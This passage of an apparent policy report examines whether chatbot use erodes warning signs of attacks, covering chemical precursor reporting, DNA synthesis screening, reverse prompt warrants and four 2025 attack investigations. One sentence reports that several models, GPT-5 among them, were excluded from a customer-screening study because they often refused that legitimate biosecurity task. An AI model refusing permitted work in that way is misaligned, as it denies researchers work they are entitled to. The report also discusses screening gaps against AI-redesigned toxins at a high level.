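- insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

Sellers must report a transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious, even if they refused the sale. They report to the national contact point of the country where the customer bought or tried to buy the chemical, and this contact point must be reachable at all hours. The report must include the reasons for suspicion and, if possible, the customer's identity. Sellers who supply the restricted chemicals to businesses must also ask about the buyer's trade and intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months.

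Even under these rules, a seller probably would not have reported Breivik's first purchase. A single small order shows none of the five signs unless the customer behaves strangely. A seller would have been more likely to report his fertilizer purchase, since the quantity or his being new to farming might have seemed odd. But he had a registered farming company, so he could have given a satisfactory answer if the seller had asked about his trade.

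The regulation would have helped more with the confusion over who should handle a tip, because it requires each country to name a contact point. But the article that gives sellers 24 hours to report sets no deadline for the authorities to investigate. In Norway, customs took 11 days to pass on Breivik's name, and PST then took nearly five months to assign the case.

EUbusiness reports that the European Commission set up a program to monitor the regulation's results and impact. Whether the duty to report works depends on how many reports concern people who are preparing an attack, and on how many such people buy chemicals without being reported, so the total number of reports is not enough to judge it. The unreported purchases are especially hard to count, because they usually come to light only if police later catch the buyer.

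### What changes when a model supplies the instructions

Someone who learns from a language model what to buy must still obtain it. The bank records the payment and the seller records the sale, whether the buyer learned about the chemical from a library book, a website or a model's answer from memory. DNA orders leave a similar record. Purchases should therefore remain a sign of misuse even when there are no searches to detect, except in attacks that require no unusual materials.

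The Norwegian commission found that the only trace of Breivik came from his equipment purchases. Customs found his name through trade and payment records, without using his search history, so the December warning would have been the same if a chatbot had answered all his questions.

PST and the commission also disagreed about what a security service should watch. PST looked mainly for intentions, but acknowledged that these are hard to detect in someone who acts alone, because there are no group messages to intercept. The commission wanted more attention to capacity, meaning the weapons, chemicals and equipment a person acquires. It considered recording a conspicuous purchase much less intrusive than the usual methods of uncovering violent political intentions. PST had already objected to this in its review, five months before the commission reported. It argued that it would have to hold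 data on a great many people, most of whom had bought lawful goods, and that this might not be effective. If more people plan in private chats with AI models instead of through searches and websites, signs of intention will become harder to find outside AI providers' logs, which strengthens the commission's argument.

Purchases may still become a weaker signal in two ways. Both are inferences from how the warning signs work, and no one has shown either effect in the cases described here.

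A buyer who has consulted a model may make fewer mistakes that would arouse a seller's suspicion. Two of the five signs in the EU regulation depend on a customer seeming confused about a chemical or its use, and a chatbot is good at clearing up confusion. How much this matters depends on how many attackers would otherwise have made such mistakes. According to the manifesto he posted online, Breivik had prepared an innocent explanation for his first purchase without a chatbot's help. Chatbots would probably make the most difference to less careful buyers, whom sellers now have the best chance of noticing. Sellers would still see what a customer ordered and how much.

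Analysts may also have no searches to corroborate a small purchase. A payment of 121 kroner means little by itself, but it would mean much more if the buyer had searched the same week for how to make a bomb. If the buyer asked a model instead, the search company would have no record of it, though the model's provider might have the prompt.

This loss would probably matter only once officers already had good reason to suspect someone. In December 2010, PST had no grounds for coercive measures such as a house search against any of the 41 people, and it would probably have had trouble getting their search histories. It could have looked at what Breivik had written publicly online, but its review concluded that others on the same sites were more extreme. The commission doubted that monitoring everyone's internet traffic for keywords was worth the harm to democratic debate. The records most likely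 to have strengthened the case against Breivik at that stage were those of his other purchases, which would still have existed if he had used a chatbot.

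## DNA orders and access to pathogen data

A chemical seller has to judge customers largely by their behavior. A company that makes DNA to order can also examine the product before shipping it, because the customer must send the exact sequence. Biosecurity specialists rely heavily on this checkpoint because DNA synthesis is "where digital designs are transformed into physical instructions" (*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*). Pathogen genome databases could in principle be another checkpoint, but people can read much of their content anonymously.

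### From an order to a decision

A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Most customers order DNA for harmless work, such as developing vaccines and diagnostics. But Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* that someone could use purchased DNA to create a pathogen without having a sample of it.

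DNA synthesis screening begins with software that compares the order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. Screeners call a match a "sequence of concern", though many matches are harmless. Pathogens share ordinary genes with harmless organisms, and vaccine researchers often need genes from dangerous pathogens. Some tools therefore rank their matches, but the industry has no common scale. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) report in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* that a tool called Aclid treats a gene as a lower concern if it only carries out routine cell functions. Another, UltraSEQ, sorts matches into five tiers.

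The company also checks the customer. Carter and colleagues describe forms from IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that helps DNA makers with screening. Every new customer gives a name, contact details, shipping address and institution. The company looks for the name on government watchlists and checks that the addresses fit the institution. Customers who order a sequence of concern must also give stronger proof of identity, for example on a video call. They must explain what the DNA is for and document their research or project. If their institution has a biosafety officer, the officer can sign the form to confirm that the institution approved the work.

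A human reviewer then ships the order, refuses it or asks for more documents. This decision is often hard because customers asked about their purpose often write only "research purposes", and no reviewer is an expert on every organism. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess flagged sequences from several organisms and came away with "new appreciation for the other side". Innocent customers can also fail the simpler checks. For example, researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses.

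Checking customers costs much more than checking sequences. For gene-length orders, Acelas and colleagues cite estimates of £0.10 per order to check the sequence and £0.95 to check the customer. The customer check costs £73 for an order the software has flagged. If these estimates are comparable, at most about one order in 77 is flagged, because a higher share would push the average customer check above £0.95. The sequence narrows a huge number of people to a short list, as the victim's address did in the Pennsylvania case, but it does so before anyone has been harmed.

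### Where screening is voluntary and where it is required

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have long screened DNA orders voluntarily. An international standard followed in 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country is obliged to adopt it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

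On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of U.S. federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in a laboratory) only from approved suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a sequence), using a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The synthesizers must block any job that such a screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

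Screeners will have to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will have to report concerns they cannot resolve. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that suppliers must keep records of screening and customer interactions for at least eight years, so the records should still exist if police investigate someone years after an order. But a report is useful as an early warning only if an official follows it up, and the Norwegian tip about Breivik failed at that step.

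The policy does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. NTI argues that suppliers serving only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Biosecurity experts quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* had other reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some key wording vague, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it leaves out machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford was unsure NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

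AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would extend mandatory gene synthesis screening to every company selling to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests. A House bill introduced on August 31, 2026, is in committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that life scientists, security experts and former White House officials have also called for mandatory screening.

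Britain relies on guidance it published in October 2024. A government minister, Lord Vallance, described it as voluntary in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026).

The EU's proposed Biotech Act would introduce common screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. In July 2026, Acelas and colleagues described the proposal as a draft that could still change. Meanwhile, companies face "divergent or absent national rules", according to a text published by the Council of the EU. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares the proposed mandatory approach with voluntary guidance, as in Britain, and with conditions on public funding, as in the new American policy.

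### Toxins redesigned by AI

Screening software works best when an order resembles a sequence already in its database. AI tools for protein design can produce sequences that look quite different from a known toxin but might still act like it.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested how well DNA order screening detects dangerous proteins redesigned by AI in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*. They used an open-source AI tool to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The systems missed thousands of the variants.

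The researchers then worked with the systems' makers on a software update. GlobalSpec reported that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. This can't be compared directly with the first result, which was a count across all the variants rather than a percentage of the most dangerous ones.

The variants were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would work as toxins. If most would not, the systems missed fewer real threats than the first result suggests. But even one working toxin among the remaining 3% could matter a great deal. The study also started from known proteins, so it offers little evidence about dangerous proteins unlike any on record. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge.

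A missed sequence can also weaken the customer check. Companies usually ask about a customer's purpose and research only after the software flags an order. If it flags nothing, the customer gets only the basic identity check.

This weakness comes from specialized design tools and would exist even if no chatbot could answer a question from memory. The study gives some reason for optimism, since developers were able to update the software once they knew about the problem. They have no comparable way to recover the warning sign that is lost when someone gets an answer from a model's memory and no web search is made.

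### Who reads pathogen databases

Reading about a pathogen leaves a much weaker record than ordering its DNA. GenBank, the US government's main public collection of genetic sequences, lets anyone search and download without an account. Its servers receive users' network addresses but not their names. Researchers can also download large parts of the collection and search their own copies. The US health agency ASPR cites "the open availability of genetic sequence data" among its concerns on its *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page.

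Some databases require users to identify themselves. Scientists who use GISAID to share influenza and coronavirus sequences must register and accept its terms. These rules mainly protect the interests of the scientists who contribute data. The US National Institutes of Health requires researchers to apply for access to much of its individual human genetic data, to protect the privacy of the people who provided it.

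There appears to be no public case in which a pathogen database's log gave the first warning of an attack. This isn't surprising, as most people who look up a dangerous virus are scientists, students or doctors. Staff at a DNA company must decide whether to ship a flagged order, but no one has to make a similar decision before an open database provides a record. Biosecurity monitors therefore probably lose little early warning when someone asks a chatbot instead of visiting GenBank. Prosecutors may lose more, because they would have no browser history of visits to pathogen records to show a court.

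Recent proposals would create better records for the most dangerous data. Wittmann and colleagues set a precedent in 2025 when they withheld some of their data and code from open publication. Researchers who want the sensitive parts must apply to IBBIS, which considers who the applicants are and why they need the material.

In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed "biosecurity data levels", modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would remain open. Stricter controls would apply to a small share, especially data linking changes in a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, because AI models trained on such data might learn to predict or design those traits. The Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), also includes governing biological data among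 its measures for prevention, alongside DNA screening.

Tiers like these could make access logs far more useful. If only 300 approved people had opened a dataset, investigators would have a short list of names rather than an unknown number of anonymous readers. But the controls would have to be narrow, because scientists facing an outbreak need sequences quickly. They would also do little about data that are already public. After a database restricts access, a model could still supply the same facts from memory unless its developer had removed such material before training.

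### What a model can replace

| What a person needs | Can an answer from memory replace it? | Outside record likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook facts about a pathogen | Usually | The provider's log, if it keeps one |
| The findings of a published paper | Often, if the paper was in the training data | The provider's log, if it keeps one |
| A long, exact genetic sequence | Not reliably | A database visit, often without a name |
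| Data under controlled access | Not if the data were kept out of training | An application and an access log |
| Synthetic DNA | No | The order, the customer's details and the payment |

As with chemicals, someone who uses a chatbot still has to order the DNA from a company, which would require the same sequence and identification as before.

Not every route to a dangerous pathogen involves ordering DNA. Gronvall warned that DNA can also be modified without synthesizing it from scratch, and called screening orders only one measure among many.

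### How much a screener needs to know about the customer

A customer's research history can matter a great deal once the software has flagged an order. A virologist who has published on a virus for ten years has an obvious reason to order one of its genes, while a software engineer with no laboratory does not. Carter and colleagues compared four sets of screening rules from 2024: the American and British guidance, the industry consortium's protocol and the international standard. Under all four, companies should verify that customers have a legitimate use for sequences of concern, and three explicitly recommend checking an individual's research history. None explicitly calls for judging the stated use against that history or a business plan, though three imply it.

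Carter and colleagues write that a company can rely on a biosafety officer's approval of the work instead of assessing the planned use itself. Without such approval, its staff have to look through the customer's publications, grants and collaborations, which is laborious and may not explain why the customer needs that particular sequence.

Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI models could gather this evidence. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and gave each a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Some profiles were of researchers with no relevant background, which the screeners were supposed to notice. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was correct on 90.2% of the checks of affiliation, institution, email domain and sanctions, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. It also searched for relevant publications and patents. Screening with the model cost $1.18 per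 customer, including a human's final review, compared with $14.04 without the model. The team had to exclude several other models, including GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

Cheaper checks could persuade more companies to screen. The test showed that a model can confirm a real scientist's record, but it included no impostors, so it did not show whether a model can spot someone using that scientist's name.

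Even a thorough check rarely establishes whether a customer is an attacker. Suppose that one flagged order in 100,000 comes from an attacker, that no attacker has relevant published work, and that one legitimate customer in 20 also has none. Finding no such work would raise the odds that the customer is an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000. That is a good reason to ask for more documents, but not to accuse the customer of anything. The check also offers little protection against a qualified scientist with harmful intentions, whose record would look reassuring.

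The "research history" in these rules means a person's published work and professional record, not their search engine queries. DNA companies do not normally see customers' searches, so they lose no evidence when a customer asks a chatbot instead. As with chemical buyers, a chatbot could still help a customer explain an order more convincingly. This is a reason to give more weight to evidence that customers can't simply write themselves. Acelas and colleagues, for example, accepted peer-reviewed papers and government registries as sources but not LinkedIn profiles or personal websites.

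## Prompts as evidence: the first known warrant to identify a ChatGPT user

When someone asks a chatbot instead of Google, the question still reaches a company, and police can ask that company who typed it. In the first publicly known case, agents used a federal warrant to order OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts. The warrant became public in Maine in October 2025. The agents knew what the suspect had typed because he had told them, an advantage few investigators will have.

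### Two harmless prompts

Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, had been looking since 2019 for someone who ran or moderated at least 15 dark web forums, some of which contained child sexual abuse material. Agents knew him only by a username. While chatting with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared two examples, neither related to the crimes. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. In the other, ChatGPT had written him a comic poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

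Agents obtained their warrant that September. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), they specified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, its approximate date of April 18, 2025, and ChatGPT's answers. They demanded his name, login details, session history and IP addresses for that month. They also wanted his other conversations and payment data, according to heise online's *Precedent*.

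OpenAI sent a spreadsheet whose contents are not public, but agents identified the man without it. He had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* recounts that he also said he was too heavy to join the military, and that recruiters confirmed an applicant had been over the weight limit. These clues led agents to a 36-year-old who had worked at a US air base in Germany, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy. Gizmodo also reports that the government never asked OpenAI for identifying information, but the warrant terms listed by the Congressional Research Service contradict this.

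The case suggests that OpenAI can find an account from a prompt. We don't know whether the spreadsheet alone would have led agents to the suspect.

### How the warrant differed from a keyword warrant

*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant For ChatGPT Prompts* (Brewster, 2025) describes the warrant as the first public example of a "reverse AI prompt request". Lawyers now use the term "reverse prompt warrant" for a court order that requires an AI provider to identify who entered a given prompt. As with a keyword warrant, police start with some text and ask a company to identify the person who typed it.

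In the Pennsylvania rape case, police guessed that the attacker had searched for the victim's address, but agents in Maine didn't have to guess what the user had typed.

Guessing the wording is harder with prompts. Nearly everyone looking for 123 Main Street types those words, but people can ask for an explanation of the same chemical reaction in many ways, over several messages and in any language. A search for one exact wording would miss most of them. Software that scores how similar two passages are in meaning would let a provider catch more paraphrases, but it would also flag more innocent people, and a judge could hardly tell from the warrant whom it covered.

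The answers helped agents in Maine too. A chatbot usually chooses each token partly at random, so two people who type the same prompt tend to get different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that two answers which have matched so far have a 90% chance of matching at the next token. The chance that they match for 200 tokens is

0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000007

or less than one in a billion. A long answer copied word for word is therefore almost as good as an account number.

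The Maine warrant asked only for the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy answers, whereas a keyword search at Google produces an anonymous list that agents must narrow. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the Stanford surveillance law specialist Riana Pfefferkorn considers false matches highly unlikely because the request was so specific. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) classes the warrant with ordinary targeted demands. The paper is right about the warrant's scope, although agents did not yet know the user's name.

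OpenAI's own rules might block a broader demand. Its policy for government requests, which took effect in January 2026, requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue" (OpenAI, 2025). Pfefferkorn thinks a demand for a list of everyone who had entered some prompt would violate this rule. But a judge who signs a warrant doesn't have to follow company policy. OpenAI, like Google in Washington, might also have to comply with a warrant before challenging its constitutionality.

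### Whether police need a warrant for chats

The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in the 1980s, limits what companies may disclose about the messages and files they handle for customers. Police can get some account details with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain than a warrant, but the contents of communications have stronger protection.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn argues that police need a warrant for both prompts and answers. She argues that a chat counts as the contents of an electronic communication even though no other person takes part, because courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years and have counted search queries as contents. The Act applies to "electronic communication services" and "remote computing services" (which include cloud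 computing companies), and she thinks AI providers fall into at least one of these groups. She cites the surveillance lawyers Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, who reach similar conclusions from the Act's legislative history.

The government has acted as if it agrees. The agent in Maine cited the Act in his affidavit, though Pfefferkorn concedes that he may have copied the wording from a template for email. In January 2026 the FBI also got a warrant for an already identified harassment suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*.

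The statutory argument has two weaknesses. First, privacy lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* broadly shared Pfefferkorn's view but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated. Second, even where the Act applies, its text lets the government obtain some content without a warrant. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, want Congress to change this.

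Much of the protection therefore comes from the Constitution. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that people reasonably expect their stored emails to stay private, and that the Act is unconstitutional where it allows police to read them without a warrant. Suarez and Mieczkowski consider this a firmer basis for protecting chats than *Chatrie*, which concerned location data. The source of the protection matters to defendants because the Act, unlike the Fourth Amendment, gives them no way to exclude evidence.

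Company policy fills some of the gap for now. OpenAI releases prompts and answers only under a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. xAI's policy is looser, requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

A warrant for a known suspect's chats is hard to stop. In *United States v. Kim*, a securities fraud case in New York, the defendant argued that his ChatGPT records would reveal his defense strategy. Inner City Press (2026) reported that on June 15, 2026, the judge told OpenAI to wait while she considered this. She then refused to quash the warrant, though the defendant can still claim privilege over particular items. In February, another New York judge had ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a different defendant's conversations with Claude, partly because they were not confidential. Privilege and privacy are separate doctrines,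 though prosecutors may try to extend that reasoning to privacy. An email to a friend, for example, isn't privileged, but under *Warshak* police still need a warrant to get it from the email provider.

### Whether reverse prompt warrants are lawful

In *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argues more broadly that the Act probably doesn't authorize reverse searches of any kind, and that such searches likely violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on general warrants. If he is right about the Act, it gives agents no authority to demand an unknown user's name.

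He proposes banning all reverse searches except the types Congress specifically permits, starting with only geofence warrants. To get one, police would have to be investigating a serious crime and show that the search was necessary, and the law would cap how many people a company could identify. Reverse prompt warrants would remain illegal until Congress added them.

Ohm worries that companies must search through millions of people's data to find a few. That objection is strongest when police ask for everyone who raised a topic. It seems weaker for the Maine warrant, which could hardly have exposed anyone but the man who had described his own chats. Banning both kinds of request would deprive investigators of a fairly precise tool for little gain in privacy. Still, OpenAI presumably had to search other people's chats to find his, so someone who objects to that search would also object to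 the Maine warrant.

No federal court had issued a binding decision on reverse chatbot warrants by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Chatrie*, decided the next month, did not mention AI. NACDL, the defense lawyers' association, argues that prompts are "not materially different from keyword search queries" and deserve the same protection. But courts disagree about how much protection search queries deserve. Colorado's Supreme Court has said judges must examine warrants for search histories with "scrupulous exactitude", because looking things up is part of free expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski think this reasoning applies more strongly to prompts, in which people often reason aloud.

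No second reverse prompt warrant appears to have become public in 2026. The Grok and *Kim* warrants each named a known person. Other reverse prompt warrants may exist under seal, as the Maine warrant did at first.

### How long providers keep chats

A warrant can only produce chats that still exist. Under policies published by late 2025, OpenAI kept an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it, then normally erased it within 30 days. Anthropic did much the same for Claude, but could keep chats for up to five years if the user let the company train models on them. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but could keep for up to three years any that its human reviewers had read. Business customers often have different terms.

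Police can ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and can extend the request once for another 90. This helps most when they already know which account they need. In Maine, agents asked in September for a prompt from April. If the suspect had deleted that chat in June, OpenAI would normally have erased it before the warrant arrived.

A court order in an unrelated case would probably have saved it. In May 2025, the magistrate judge in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including chats that users deleted or had marked "temporary". District Judge Sidney Stein refused OpenAI's request to lift the order in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare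 Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). EFF objected that the order disregarded the privacy rights of millions of people who weren't involved in the dispute. The court later narrowed the order, but the plaintiffs could still seek the chats OpenAI had already preserved.

In January 2026 Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million logs with users' identities removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* reports that the company had offered to run keyword searches and hand over only the relevant conversations. OpenAI can therefore search at least millions of chats by text, as a broad reverse prompt warrant would require.

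### How often governments ask

Government requests to OpenAI have grown about elevenfold in 18 months. The company's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page give these counts:

| Period | Account details only | Prompts, answers or files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

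These numbers are still far smaller than the tens of thousands of search warrants Google handles each year. Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025, then two for content and 20 for account details in the second half. OpenAI's figures exclude national security requests, which it is allowed to report only as a range (0 to 249 in late 2025).

Neither company counts reverse warrants separately, although EFF has urged AI companies to publish the number of bulk demands. OpenAI's figures do limit how many accounts any one request could have covered. In the second half of 2025, when agents obtained the Maine warrant, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 content requests covering 84 accounts. If each request covered at least one account, none covered more than 23, so OpenAI did not hand over the chats of hundreds of users under any one ordinary warrant in that period. It has not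 published a similar breakdown for 2026.

### Whether a prompt log can replace a search log

With a known suspect, a prompt log can do the same job as a search history, provided that the chats still exist. Finding an unknown suspect is harder. The chance that a reverse prompt warrant catches the offender is roughly

q = P(asked a chatbot) × P(used this provider) × P(chat still exists) × P(search finds it)

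where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If all four were 70%, the warrant would catch the offender only about 24% of the time. Police with a keyword warrant face similar uncertainties, but most people use Google, and a name or address is easy to match. They could send warrants to several AI providers, at the cost of more work and more innocent people's chats.

Prompts containing a victim's name or address would best substitute for search records, because those words are as distinctive in a chat as in a search box. Keyword warrants already work poorly for technical questions, which would be even harder to find in chats because their wording varies so much.

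Like a keyword warrant, a reverse prompt warrant offers little early warning. OpenAI can disclose data without a warrant if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. It does not require emergency requests to identify the account, as it does for warrants, so police could in principle ask who typed a threatening prompt. But they would already have to know about the prompt, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025.

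## Whether chats reveal more intent than searches: four attack investigations

A prompt log can replace a search history only if it reveals as much about the user's intent. It might well reveal more, because chatbot users often give reasons, describe their feelings and ask follow-up questions. Four investigations from 2025 offer some evidence. The Florida State University suspect's chats probably revealed far more than a list of searches would have. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs, the chats that officials have described consist of technical questions that the attackers could have typed into Google. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat uncovered an alleged poison plot, but Indian reports don't confirm that officers recovered any chatbot history.

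In none of the four cases did a conversation with a chatbot lead police to the suspect.

### Technical questions in Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before explosives in the truck went off. Nobody else died. Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues (2025) reported the next day in *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound* that police soon had his name because his identification was inside the truck.

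Six days after the explosion, police presented some of the questions the bomber had asked ChatGPT. According to Scripps News' *Investigators*, he asked how much explosive he would need, how to set it off, where to buy fireworks and how they compared with other explosives. Scripps reports that he also asked how to buy a firearm without identifying himself, while CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that the item was a phone. He asked his questions over about an hour in the days before the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*.

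These accounts mention no prompt in which he explained why he wanted to know. Some of the questions are ordinary, since many people ask where to buy fireworks in late December. His wish to stay anonymous is more suspicious, and so is the combination of topics within an hour. But if he had asked Google the same questions, an investigator would have noticed the same things in his search history.

His reasons were elsewhere on his phone, in a six-page document that police called a manifesto, in two letters and in a journal of his preparations. The journal recorded that he bought guns on December 27, collected the truck and bought exploding targets (used for shooting practice) the next day, and bought what police believe was fuel the day after. It also showed that he had first planned to attack a glass walkway at the Grand Canyon. Police did not know why he changed his mind, and the prompts they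 described don't explain it.

The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game changer", referring to the help Livelsberger got in building a device. The prompts added little evidence of intent to what was already in the journal and the manifesto. Neither the FBI nor the local police had known of Livelsberger beforehand. McMahill doubted that any agency could have flagged the prompts, though OpenAI had received them as Livelsberger typed.

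The chat evidence from Palm Springs, California, is even thinner. On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring several other people. CBS News reported that an FBI official said the next day he believed Bartkus was the person found beside the vehicle. Agents recovered a phone that Bartkus had set up to film the explosion. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025) describes a website with a 30-minute recording, which he seems to have uploaded as the bomb went off. In a recorded manifesto, he explained why he had chosen the clinic.

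Bartkus had consulted a chatbot nearly four months earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application it does not name, which show that he researched how to make powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate, an explosives precursor. Three days later, Daniel Park came to stay for two weeks, and the two allegedly ran experiments in the garage. Prosecutors charged Park with supplying about 270 pounds of the chemical.

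The chat helps prosecutors argue that the experiments involved explosives. It is weaker evidence of what Park knew or wanted, because Bartkus wrote the prompts.

Someone who had read those prompts in January would probably not have recognized a planned attack. iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, which describes the complaint, reports that the discussion centered on how to create the most powerful blast. Neither account mentions a clinic, a date or a victim. Bartkus was also a longtime rocket builder, so a question about explosions could also have come from his hobby.

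His public posts came closer to a warning. ABC7's *Palm Springs police chief believes others may have known* (2025) reports that he had shared videos of homemade explosive devices, some of them six years old, and messages alluding to his plans. Park's online purchases of ammonium nitrate, made in several transactions between October 2022 and May 2025, also left records. Even so, an FBI official said no law enforcement agency was really tracking either man.

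### Thirteen months of messages in Florida

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Police shot the suspect, a 20-year-old student named Phoenix Ikner, and took him into custody the same day, according to News4JAX's *1 year after FSU shooting, records reveal suspect's ChatGPT messages* (2026). Newsday reported that he has pleaded not guilty. His trial should begin on June 8, 2027, after several delays, the latest of which is covered in WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

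Police therefore had their suspect before anyone outside OpenAI looked at his chats. OpenAI told the Florida Phoenix that it learned of the shooting in late April, identified an account it believed was the suspect's and reported it to the police without being asked. Orlando Weekly republished the Phoenix's report.

The log contains more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024, or over 30 a day if ChatGPT's replies are included. Ikner asked about homework, haircuts, clothes and his weight, and had ChatGPT draft messages to women he liked. He described his loneliness and repeatedly told it he was thinking of suicide. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* reports that court filings list more than 270 photos and conversations from the account as exhibits.

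The log also shows an interest in political violence. WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), based on records the station obtained from the state attorney, describes a 2024 conversation about whether the Oklahoma City bombing was justified. In March 2025, Ikner asked whether the Columbine and Virginia Tech shooters counted as terrorists.

His questions became much more specific on the day of the attack. The night before, he had written that God had given up on him. In the morning he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, and how many victims it usually takes for a shooting to get media coverage. A minute after ChatGPT answered, he added, "what about 3 plus at fsu". He then asked about guns, what happens to school shooters in prison and when the student union was busiest. He asked his last question, about a shotgun's safety,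 three minutes before the shooting began.

In the excerpts these news organizations published, Ikner never says outright that he is going to attack anyone. But the place, the timing and the order of his questions would have given anyone who read that morning's messages from start to finish good reason to infer it.

A search history would have preserved some of this. People often ask search engines when a building is busy or how a gun works, and finding both queries from the same morning would have alarmed an investigator. But no one would type "what about 3 plus at fsu" into a search box, because it makes sense only as a reply to what ChatGPT had just written. That message also connects a number of victims to his own campus.

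The log also matters more here because investigators say Ikner used his stepmother's former service weapon, so he didn't leave the usual purchase record for that gun.

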